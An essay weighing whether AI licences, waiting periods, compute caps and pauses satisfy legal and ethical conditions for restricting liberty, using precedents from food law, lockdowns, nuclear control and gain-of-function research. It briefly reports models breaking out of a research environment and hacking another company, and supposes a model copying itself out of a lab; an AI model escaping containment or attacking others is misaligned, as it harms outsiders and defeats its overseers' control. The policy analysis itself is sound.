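*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses the principle to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI as a threat to human survival. Much of its support comes from cases in which European judges accepted restrictions on food, chemicals and other products despite scientific uncertainty.

One of these cases arose from BSE, a fatal cattle disease that can spread to people through beef. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1998 that EU institutions could protect public health without waiting until the "reality and seriousness" of the risks became fully apparent. It accepted in 2008 that authorities may restrict an activity when the available studies are too inconclusive to determine whether a risk exists or how large it is, and added in 2010 that the restrictions must be objective and non-discriminatory.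 In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a case about electronic cigarettes, the court held that the authorities had a duty to act once they learned of serious scientific information alleging risks from a relatively new product.

Trade law gives governments some discretion when experts disagree. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in meat, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges said a government may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected sources. They also said precaution does not by itself override the ordinary meaning of a treaty.

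These rulings are good evidence that acting before certainty can be lawful. But they concern products that already existed and that scientists could examine for signs of harm, while a rule about next year's frontier model has to rely more on inference. Druzin and colleagues consider the alarm among leading AI experts enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They acknowledge that lawyers dispute how far the principle extends beyond the environment. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative international ruling that made it part of general international law.

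Druzin and colleagues base the state's duty on the right to life. Human rights treaties do not bind AI companies directly, but they require states to protect people from dangerous activities, whoever carries them out. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights said that the rules for such activities must govern their "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". Druzin and colleagues argue that the duty also covers people abroad if the threat comes from the state's own territory.

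How soon the harm must be expected is less settled. When police fail to protect a particular person, the European Court asks whether they knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, uses the broader standard of reasonably foreseeable threats. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint about rising seas, it considered dangers 10 to 15 years away but did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. The Committee has endorsed precaution for environmental threats, and Druzin and colleagues extend this principle to AI by analogy.

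Even if they are right, the duty is only to regulate, and they don't specify how. A state might meet it with inspections and liability rules. Their argument makes doing nothing hard to defend, but it can't show that the law requires a compute cap or a waiting period.

### Who has to prove what

A strong precautionary rule would make developers prove that a model is safe before they release it. One precedent is a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, which required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report studies showing that it would not endanger people or marine life. In a 1995 dissent, Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice supported such rules on the practical ground that the party creating a danger often holds most of the information about it. Druzin and colleagues think this applies to AI developers.

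In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, backs a call to prohibit the development of AI far beyond human ability until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hunt wants the UK to lead the effort.

This reversal seems to contradict both the public health conditions and the Siracusa Principles, which require whoever wants to restrict people to justify the restriction. If a government could restrict AI simply because developers had not proved it safe, it would not have to provide that justification.

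Governments and AI developers can both bear a burden of proof if they have to prove different things. A government would first have to justify having a licensing rule by showing that the danger is credible and that a milder rule would not work as well. The rule could then require each developer to produce evidence about its own model. In medicine, similarly, the state justifies the system of drug approval and the manufacturer supplies the trials.

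The amount of proof required still matters. Druzin and colleagues would keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". Nobody fully understands any frontier model, so that standard would amount to a ban, and a government would have to defend it as one. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty in question. Druzin and colleagues concede that the reversal lacks sufficient international support.

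### Restricting AI to protect freedom

The argument so far has assumed that the state trades liberty for safety. Oberman (2022), in *Freedom and Viruses*, rejects that assumption for lockdowns. He deliberately starts from a narrow, "negative" idea of freedom, in which only external obstacles imposed by other people can make someone unfree.

People can still physically leave home during a lockdown, but they cannot both go out and keep the money they would lose in a fine, which they could have used to do other things. According to Oberman, a virus restricts people in the same way, because they cannot both go to certain places and later do the things they need to be healthy to do. Death is the extreme case, since it prevents everything a person could have gone on to do.

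Oberman argues that viruses count as obstacles that other people impose, even though they are natural, because people spread them, usually while knowing or being in a position to know the risk. This holds even if they mean no harm. If a tyrant walled in a whole population merely to control wildlife, those people would still be unfree. A lockdown can therefore increase freedom overall, protect more valuable freedoms, or shift freedom from people who have more of it to people who have less.

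Oberman does not discuss AI, but his reasoning applies to it, in one respect more easily, because people build frontier models on purpose and nobody can dismiss the danger as a natural event. If a model contributed to mass deaths, the victims would lose all their freedom, and if people lost control of powerful systems, the survivors might lose much of theirs. A licence or waiting period would directly bind a few companies, whereas a lockdown confines nearly everyone. A compute cap would also affect chip manufacturing and data centres.

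The comparison between lockdowns and AI restrictions is weaker on probability. Oberman writes about epidemics in which a virus is already circulating. He treats risk as an objective matter of where the virus particles actually are, so a catastrophe that was never going to happen restricts nobody's freedom. Supporters of AI restrictions would have to appeal to expected losses of freedom, discounted by their likelihood. Oberman also assumes that lockdowns are effective and necessary so that he can focus on proportionality. His argument changes what is weighed on each side when judging proportionality, but a restriction that doesn't work would still be unjustified.

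### Does precaution forbid everything?

A standard objection is that the precautionary principle defeats itself. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is its most forceful proponent, and *Precautions & nature* contains its best-known wording: the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". An AI pause might itself cause harm by delaying medical advances or, as Amodei fears, letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first. If any plausible risk of serious harm were enough to rule out an action, the principle would rule out both developing AI and pausing it.

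In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel describes a dilemma raised by critics, who say that strong precaution is incoherent and that weak precaution is trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before acting. The triviality charge is less convincing for AI, where opponents of regulation do appeal to the lack of proof. Druzin and colleagues quote the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which said that a California safety bill would force developers into "speculative fiction" about imagined threats.

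The charge of incoherence is harder to answer, and Steel rejects several popular replies to it. Some defenders require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies, but the dangers of a pause may meet that threshold too. Others would consider only the danger under discussion, as when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection and ignores the growth of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and significant harm. Regulators also cannot rely on the idea that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, because imposing a regulation is itself an act that may harm people.

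Steel thinks proportionality is the answer, although he finds the usual statements of it too vague. The public health condition of the same name helps here because it requires officials to weigh a plausible risk instead of responding with automatic prohibition. When there are dangers on both sides, officials have to compare them, which may be difficult but isn't contradictory.

Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes. If people face a potentially catastrophic risk and cannot assign it a probability, he accepts a large margin of safety and asks regulators to choose the least costly means of achieving it. Druzin and colleagues cite this "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" against critics of AI regulation who rely on his work. The principle best supports restrictions when only one option could lead to catastrophe. If a badly designed pause could also lead to one, for example by handing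 control of AI to a dictatorship, the principle applies to both options and officials still have to compare them.

In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik defends caution without relying on the principle. He prefers to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and argues that this is enough to justify a high degree of caution about new and transformative technologies. This method treats the risks of acting and of waiting in the same way, so it avoids the paralysis. But it requires the probabilities that Gardiner and Sunstein assume are unavailable.

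Supporters have a more specific reply, which is that a legislature can shorten a needless waiting period, but nobody can undo a catastrophe or recall a model's weights once they have spread. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a delayed treatment. The difference in reversibility still favours restrictions that officials can lift quickly as they learn more, so a wait of 60 to 90 days is easier to defend than a compute cap with no fixed end.

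## The case that most AI restrictions fail the conditions

Critics of AI restrictions can accept all five conditions, and even agree that AI may be unsafe, but still reject most of the proposals. Childress and colleagues put the burden of moral proof on whoever prefers coercion. That burden matters most when officials are frightened, because that is when they may be least inclined to ask whether a restriction will work. Supporters of a pause have to show that it would probably prevent harm and that no milder measure would work as well. Critics think these supporters have shown only that the danger is credible.

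Critics can cite the dispute over HIV testing as a precedent. Compulsory testing of pregnant women failed every condition while doctors had no treatment to offer, no matter how deadly the virus was. Critics can argue similarly that if evaluators have no reliable test for the worst dangers of AI, the public learns little from their approval of a licence, and the delay protects nobody. They can also object that a pause helps only if researchers use the time to make models safer.

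Supporters can reply that the effectiveness condition requires only probable success. In the HIV case a discovery changed the verdict, and a waiting period is partly meant to give researchers time for similar discoveries. This is a good defence of a short wait with a stated research purpose, but it does little to justify a halt whose supporters can't say what would end it.

### Montana's right to compute

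The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) puts a burden of this kind into law. It finds that the rights to property and free expression in the state constitution include a fundamental right to own and use computing tools. State and local governments may restrict the lawful private use of these tools only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

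The wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the test that New York's limits on worship failed in 2020. It covers necessity and least infringement, and "demonstrably" seems to set a higher standard than the good-faith belief and sound reasons that Childress and colleagues accept. The Act includes necessity twice, because it defines a compelling interest as one that the state cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act does not require officials to explain a restriction to the people affected.

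Public health and safety appear only in the preamble, which notes that technology industry leaders have expressed concern about high risks from some uses of powerful computing. The Act gives four examples of compelling interests: risk policies for AI-run critical infrastructure, action against fraud and deception, protection from harmful deepfakes, and the control of nuisances from data centres. The examples do not include preventing a pandemic started with a model's help or the loss of control over a model, but the list is expressly open-ended, so a court could recognise either as a compelling interest.

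The Act imposes one safety duty of its own. When an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, whoever uses the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The policy is due only after the system is running, and the Act sets no deadline or penalty. Legislators weakened this duty, judging by the bill's title, which once referred to "shutdown capabilities" and now refers to a risk management policy. The duty does not cover chatbots whose terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

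ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* is a model bill that the American Legislative Exchange Council drafted for state lawmakers to adopt. It includes Montana's test and the same four examples, but not the infrastructure duty. The bill doesn't require risk policies, but a state that passed it could require them later.

The trade association NetChoice (2026) testified in January for New Hampshire's version, HB 1124. By NetChoice's account, the bill uses the same test and relies on the state constitution's protection of privacy as well as expression. NetChoice argued that well-meant rules often require developers to remove all risk, which makes compliance so expensive that the rules amount to a ban. That objection is fair against the standard of full understanding that Druzin and colleagues propose, but weaker against a 60-day wait. NetChoice also said the bill lets the state step in "where there is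 real harm", which leaves unclear what the state may do about a harm that hasn't happened yet.

An obvious objection to all three texts is that they apply a test meant for people's basic liberties to industrial equipment. Since the late 1930s, American courts have reviewed ordinary business regulation far more leniently. A person confined at home loses much more than a company that must wait 60 days before using its newest model for research, even assuming companies can hold such liberties. The link between computing and free expression is plausible for someone who writes and publishes code on a laptop, but less so for a training run across thousands of chips.

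### A state compute cap under Montana's test

If a Montana agency forbade training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the example ceiling in the Pause Button paper, the ban would count as a government action under the Act. The Act covers any rule, test or permit that restricts how owners normally use their computing resources, including hardware. Training a model is a lawful purpose unless some other law forbids it. A developer who challenged the ban might also have to show that it infringed rights to property or free expression, because the Act doesn't make clear whether every restriction on computing does so.

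The agency would then need a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths would surely qualify if the judges believed that models above the ceiling posed that threat. The agency could cite the preamble as a sign that legislators took such dangers seriously. The developer could answer that legislators knew of the concern and still left it off their list.

The cap would probably fail the necessity test. The developer could move the training run to a data centre in Wyoming, so the cap would barely reduce the risk to anyone, including people in Montana, and a rule that doesn't achieve its purpose can't be necessary for it. The agency would also have to explain why security requirements or outside testing would not be enough. It would be difficult to show that the cap is narrowly tailored too, because it would stop a harmless weather-forecasting model that was large enough and allow a smaller model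 trained to design pathogens.

A wider cap would not fail for the same reasons. The Act binds only state and local government, so a federal licence or a federal law carrying out a treaty would not be subject to this test. A developer would also find it harder to avoid a cap that covered more territory. Even within Montana, the Act mainly restrains agencies, counties and cities, because the legislature could pass a cap of its own and a later statute ordinarily prevails over an earlier one. A similar Ohio bill, HB 392, names only state agencies and local governments.

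### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best-known alternative to restricting who may build AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly. A more capable model has little effect until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around it. This happens especially slowly in dangerous settings such as hospitals, partly because safety rules already apply. They therefore expect society to have time to adapt, and they think people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention.

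They also doubt that anyone can make a model safe in isolation. A model that drafts a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish a sales pitch from an attempt to steal a password. The better defences against such fraud apply after the email is written, in email filters and the security of the targeted accounts.

On policy, they contrast resilience with nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences to build or release models, export controls and bans on publishing weights. They argue that governments would struggle to enforce such limits because knowledge of how to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. If the limits did work, society would come to depend on a few developers, and one flaw or break-in could affect everybody. Resilience means preparing to withstand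 and recover from harm, for example by protecting critical infrastructure, reporting incidents and building expertise inside government. Many of these steps would be useful even if AI turns out to be less normal than they expect.

In terms of the five conditions, Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation is probably ineffective, that it creates dangers of its own, and that resilience is a less restrictive alternative. Schmit and colleagues take a similar position in preferring soft law. But nonproliferation fails the necessity condition on this ground only if resilience would protect people equally well. An email filter that blocks thousands of fraudulent messages can let a few through without disaster, but a society may not be able to absorb even one engineered pandemic.

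Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of Lifland's AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI with fully human-level abilities would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future, and that a secret explosion in AI capabilities would be bad. The normal-technology view is therefore not an objection to every possible restriction. It is most useful against measures that governments would impose before there is good reason to think AI has stopped being normal.

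An incident in July 2026 weakens the argument from slow adoption. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The danger arose during the developer's own research, so slow adoption by customers did nothing to reduce it. Critics of restrictions can point out that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls, though no law required a pause. Supporters of restrictions can reply that OpenAI did so after its models had attacked a company that had never agreed to the risk.

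### What carries over from the critique of lockdowns

Opponents of strong AI rules can also borrow from a philosophical critique of COVID-19 policy. *Civil Liberties in a Lockdown* accepts that governments may override civil liberties to avert a disaster, but argues that public support for lockdowns was much stronger than the arguments for them warranted. It does not conclude that lockdowns were wrong.

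The paper first rejects the principle that governments should save as many lives as possible, no matter what else people must give up. Almost nobody accepts this principle in other areas, where it would require measures such as much lower speed limits. Likewise, a small chance of AI catastrophe can't by itself justify unlimited restrictions. The comparison with driving is weaker on consent, because drivers accept some danger in return for getting around faster, while many of the people an AI catastrophe would kill may have gained little from the technology.

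The paper next rejects the idea that governments should simply defer to experts. People are more likely to recognise someone as an expert if that person shares their politics, and an epidemiologist has no special authority on how to weigh infections against lost schooling. This argument applies well to AI. Druzin and colleagues rely on the alarm of leading AI researchers, which is evidence about how models might fail but much weaker evidence that the benefits of requiring a licence outweigh the drawbacks.

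A sufficiently grave emergency can override the remaining presumption in favour of liberty. The paper draws four tests from the Siracusa Principles and UN statements. The restriction must be short, must not be a pretext for targeting particular groups, and must do much more good than harm, and there must be no milder measure that can achieve comparable results. For each test, the paper finds it uncertain whether lockdowns pass.

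The evidence that restrictions outlast their purpose should worry supporters of AI controls. The US government passed the Espionage Act in 1917 to deal with wartime spying, and the Obama and Trump administrations used it against suspected leakers a century later. An international registry of advanced chips could outlast its purpose in the same way, and so could an agency's power to extend a 60-day wait. The defined administrative process that Amodei wants would partly address the worry about pretexts, because it would make a decision to block one company's model easier to challenge, but it would do less to stop officials from extending every wait.

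The paper is weaker on costs. It cites the economist Douglas Allen, who estimated that Canadians had lost 6.3 million years of life to lockdown by March 2021. Allen used the economist Bryan Caplan's rule of thumb that a month of pandemic life is worth five-sixths of a normal month. Even if lockdown had prevented all 177,281 extra deaths in one pessimistic model, it would have saved only about 1.7 million years of life, so its costs would have been 3.6 times its benefits.

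The result depends heavily on valuing a month of pandemic life at five-sixths of a normal one, a figure nobody measured. At about 95%, the harms and benefits in that comparison would be roughly equal. The estimate also includes losses that people would have suffered without a lockdown, because fear would have kept them at home. The paper concedes that voluntary caution may have mattered more than legal orders, but argues that, if so, coercion was less necessary.

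Estimates of the harm from an AI pause could involve similar guesswork. Most of that harm would come from delayed benefits, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to model, rather than from closing schools or trapping people with abusers. People could keep using existing models during a pause, but the delays could affect people far from the restricted companies. Kahn cites a *Financial Times* report that the British government was studying the economic and security risks of losing access to frontier models, after the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

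The presumption itself is the step that carries over worst to AI. The paper bases it on the freedoms to move, assemble and choose one's work, which lockdowns denied to whole populations. A waiting period or a licence for a few companies barely affects those freedoms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is different because it would prohibit some research outright, preventing individual scientists from pursuing certain ideas about training models. The presumption is much stronger for them than for a company whose product is postponed.

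### Whether licences protect the companies that already lead

David Sacks, the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser until March 2026, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a leading company helps write rules that suit it better than its rivals or the public. Sacks says Anthropic uses fear of AI to win regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with. He called the result "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without such limits. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process so costly that no generic could reach the market.

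Sacks also offered an alternative after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him telling the two companies that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He said they needed neither an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" nor an approval process that would replace product liability. This amounts to an argument from necessity, because voluntary restraint and lawsuits would both restrict companies less than a licence would.

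Neither alternative clearly does the same job. An agreement between two companies doesn't bind the others, which could overtake them. Liability works well when a company can pay for the damage it causes, and from 9 December 2026 the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software. But a court can't make a company pay for a catastrophe that costs far more than the company is worth. Liability and regulation are also not entirely alternatives, since the law Amodei outlined in November would keep both.

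Amodei responds to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he concedes that large chains probably comply more easily. The comparison is not very reassuring, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Exemptions also protect companies only while they stay small, and one that grew enough to challenge the leaders would need the same approval as they do, with less money and experience to get it.

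Some people share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but not his conclusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Yet Karpf thinks an unregulated race between a handful of companies is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". If the worry is that Anthropic has too much influence, a regulator that can refuse its models may be part of the remedy.

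A rule can benefit the company that sponsors it and still protect the public, so the company's motives don't determine whether the rule is justified. Lost competition does count as a harm under proportionality, and the size of that harm depends on the rule's design. A licence carries the clearest risk because the cost of approval is hardest for new entrants to bear. The waiting period would mainly slow whichever company had just moved ahead, giving its rivals time to catch up. A cap on training compute could instead protect the leading companies if it let them keep models they had already trained above the cap, because no newcomer could legally train on the same scale.

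## The case that the disease analogy fails

Supporters of AI restrictions draw analogies to quarantine, while critics draw them to HIV screening and lockdowns. A sceptic could reject both sets of analogies on the grounds that AI is nothing like a disease, so lessons from disease control don't apply to it. Hardly anyone has published this objection to the five conditions, but many researchers have objected in the same way to comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, and much of that debate is relevant here.

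The conditions for restricting liberty can apply to AI even if, as the objection claims, AI doesn't spread, cause harm or respond to control as an infection does. None of the five conditions mentions infection, and the Siracusa Principles already apply similar tests outside health. For example, a judge can ask whether a curfew is necessary to control riots.

The resemblance between disease and AI does matter for predicting what a measure will do. The Toronto data suggest that SARS patients in quarantine infected fewer people, but this is no evidence that a waiting period would make AI safer. Quarantine works by keeping infected people away from others, whereas a waiting period would have to work by giving researchers time. Anyone who applies the effectiveness condition to AI therefore needs evidence about AI, or about another restriction that works the same way as the proposed one.

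### When a comparison is informative

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies do most of the research, and states disagree about how dangerous AI is.

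Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. It provides a vocabulary for describing strategic problems, including how AI's problems differ. It can show that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would probably fail for AI. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously. The two technologies would need to be closely alike only if someone wanted to copy a nuclear institution directly.

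If similarities and differences both count as lessons, it is hard to see how any analogy could fail. A stricter test is to identify the mechanism that should carry over and then look for what would block it. Hatz describes work by Sastry and colleagues that applies this test to chips and uranium. Both are physical inputs that a regulator can control more easily than knowledge. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and once someone releases a trained model's weights, hardware controls become much less effective. The second problem has no equivalent for uranium and is serious for a compute cap.

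### Whether companies have liberties to lose

Quarantine confines people, while AI rules mostly bind companies and their products. One could reply that this makes AI rules easier to justify, but a sceptic could still question whether companies have the kind of liberty the conditions protect.

Legal systems differ on whether companies have rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects individuals, and a company cannot bring a complaint under it. The US Supreme Court has recognised that corporations have free speech rights, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of companies as well as people. These legal rights don't settle whether companies have moral rights of their own, because a legislature or court may give a company rights to protect someone else. For example, a newspaper company's freedom to publish protects its reporters and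 readers.

The same reasoning plausibly applies to AI companies, whose losses matter because people own them, work for them and use their products. These losses then count as costs under proportionality, but a company doesn't have a confined person's strong claim against coercion. The necessity condition still applies, because a needlessly harsh rule harms owners, workers and users even if the company has no liberty to lose.

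Users and researchers could lose some freedom indirectly. Users would have to wait for a model that needed a licence, though Amodei's waiting period would let a company sell them a new model immediately. Researchers could not pursue some lines of work. The US government's 2017 rules for dangerous virus research listed scientific freedom among the values that reviewers should consider (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). A waiting period would limit this freedom only slightly, because researchers could keep working with older models.

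People who publish model weights for anyone to download have more at stake in licensing than companies that sell access. Some are individuals or universities, and publishing is closer to speech than selling access. They also can't comply with an order to withdraw a model that others have copied. A licence that depends on the power to withdraw approval could therefore amount to a ban for them, while a company that runs its model on its own servers could accept it easily. Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator should examine such a release beforehand because nobody can reverse it. Both points seem right, so the same licence could be proportionate for one developer and much harder to justify for another.

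### A danger that the restricted party creates

Nobody in Toronto chose to bring SARS into the city, and most people in quarantine had only been near someone who was ill. But a frontier developer builds the model that may be dangerous. This difference mostly favours restriction, because the developer is responsible for the risk in a way that a person exposed to SARS was not, and can redesign the model or decide not to build it.

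Proportionality is also harder to judge for AI than for disease, because the restricted activity may help prevent disasters as well as cause them. Keeping an exposed person at home doesn't usually delay a vaccine, but holding back AI might. Research that makes viruses more dangerous poses the same problem. The US National Institutes of Health commissioned an ethical analysis of that research, *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016).

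One of Selgelid's invented examples shows the difficulty. In it, the bird flu virus H5N1 has a 10% chance of mutating naturally and killing 100 million people, which gives 10 million expected deaths. Experiments on the virus might lead to control measures that would reduce the toll of a pandemic to 40 million. But they would add a 1% chance that an accident or misuse causes a pandemic like the natural one, and a 0.1% chance of a worse one that could kill 2.5 billion. With Selgelid's figures for each outcome, doing the research gives 9.66 million expected deaths, slightly fewer than the 10 million expected without it.

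Selgelid doubts that this settles the matter, because it may be reasonable to give up some expected benefit to avoid a loss on that scale. He suggests that a democratic government's attitude to risk should reflect its citizens' attitude. He also treats proportionality, risk reduction, justice and five other considerations as matters of degree, so a study can be more or less acceptable without passing or failing a test. Childress and colleagues, by contrast, wrote conditions for a restriction to meet, while Selgelid's framework is for judging research. An AI regulator would need to judge its own rule by the five conditions and each developer's project by something like Selgelid's list.

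### Rivals who react

AI companies and states, unlike viruses, can move abroad when a government restricts them or speed up because a competitor has slowed down. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that regulators want to hold developers accountable without driving innovation offshore. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can raise overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in that model.

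A rival's suspicion can defeat a proposal, as happened with nuclear control. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and expect rivals to object in the same way to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. A compute cap that let American companies keep models already above the limit would invite that objection.

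The Non-Proliferation Treaty was more successful. By then the two superpowers could destroy each other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers believe mutual restraint is in their interest.

This is the most damaging difference for supporters of restrictions, but the conditions still apply. People react to disease control too, by hiding symptoms or leaving a city before officials close it, and a government may conceal an outbreak because it fears travel bans. Health officials have to allow for this when they predict whether a measure will work, and so do AI regulators, although their opponents are better organised and have more to gain. The problem is worse for a long pause in one country than for a 60-day wait, which would lose a company only part of its lead. It is also less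 severe if countries can check one another's compliance. Baker, another author Hatz reviews, argues that verification for AI might become as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrated on chips.

### Learning when failure could be final

Upshur expected Toronto's officials to revise the quarantine as they learned more about SARS. AI safety rules could not be revised this way if they were too weak to stop an AI system from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to review them.

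Mengesha argues more broadly that institutions for nuclear safety and pandemics learned to coordinate over decades, partly from failures. With advanced AI, learning from failure becomes undesirable or impossible because potential harms are growing more severe while the time to respond is getting shorter. AI harms are also harder to classify than disease outbreaks. If a model copies itself out of a laboratory but then fails to improve itself, officials may not know whether they face an emergency, or what kind.

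Mengesha's answer is a register of plans. A public authority would describe possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would say in advance what would make them act and what they would do. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. This would allow some review without waiting for a disaster, but only for crises the authority had thought of.

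Officials can also learn from smaller incidents, and here the comparison with public health works well. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, start from the familiar problem that case counts during an epidemic depend on how many people get tested, how late reports arrive and how much attention the disease receives. Similarly, a rise in reported AI incidents could mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

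Abraham and colleagues propose sorting each type of AI harm into one of six phases, as health agencies did with COVID-19 when their data were poor. In the first phase, nobody has recorded any cases. In the next three, the harm occurs rarely, grows rapidly, or is endemic, meaning that it persists at a steady level. In the last two, safeguards have reduced the harm to a lower endemic level or to rare cases. Each phase calls for different measures, from early monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits.

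Researchers tested the idea on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report their collisions and the miles they drive. A public database built largely from media reports held 75 incidents from 2014 to 2025. Its monthly numbers had almost no correlation (0.12) with the official collision reports. When the researchers assigned phases to each dataset separately, the two agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount.

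Abraham and colleagues conclude that a statistical model can't determine the phase from media reports alone, and they want expert panels to judge it. For AI, this means regulators need compulsory reporting and a measure of how much people use each system, because the counts mean little without base rates. The method is much less informative about a catastrophe that has never happened, which would remain in the first phase. The researchers describe that phase as absence of evidence, not evidence of absence.

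### Drug approval and product recall

Rules for dangerous products avoid several of these differences. In the United States, a company must give the regulator trial evidence that a new drug is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. The rule binds companies, applies before the public has been harmed, and doesn't depend on infection. Few people think it wrongs the drug company. The more serious complaint comes from patients who can't get a promising treatment, and regulators let some seriously ill people take drugs that aren't yet approved.

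Drug approval is a good settled case to compare with a licence for AI models, but the comparison weakens when it comes to testing. A trial tests one drug for a particular condition in volunteers who have accepted the risk, usually starting with a small group. A frontier model has too many uses to list in advance. It can also endanger outsiders before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face in July, and approval before sale comes too late to prevent that kind of harm.

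Nuclear safety is a closer analogy in this respect. Hatz reports that Wasil and colleagues recommend the principle of "affirmative safety" that nuclear regulators use. A developer would have to show that its activities keep certain risks below fixed limits. This requirement could cover training and internal use as well as release, but it depends on a way to measure the risks, and engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands frontier models.

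A recall requires someone who can carry it out. After an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, the company suspended all its autonomous driving, and several states investigated. Abraham and colleagues attribute this response to the small number of companies that ran identifiable fleets under government permits. They contrast it with the software for making deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of people). Users had copied that software thousands of times, so no company or regulator could withdraw it.

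The researchers analysed 296 deepfake incidents and estimated that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. A rule that TikTok introduced in 2020 was followed by a significant drop, while broad government frameworks from 2022 to 2024 had no such effect. These results are tentative because the researchers estimated the use of deepfake tools from the number of users who had bookmarked eight of them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But they support the view that a restriction works best where it reaches a company that controls the system.

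### The pause on gain-of-function research

The closest precedent for an AI pause is the restriction of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial kind makes a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread so that scientists can learn how a pandemic might start. As with AI, the people being restricted create the danger themselves, they hope to prevent disasters, and a single accident could harm people worldwide.

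The dispute began in late 2011, when two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between them. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. According to Epstein, they kept extending the pause and ended it after a year.

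Government laboratories then had a series of accidents in 2014. Staff shipped live anthrax that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an engineered pandemic virus, but they showed that even leading laboratories made basic mistakes. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new federal funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (MERS is a respiratory disease related to SARS.)

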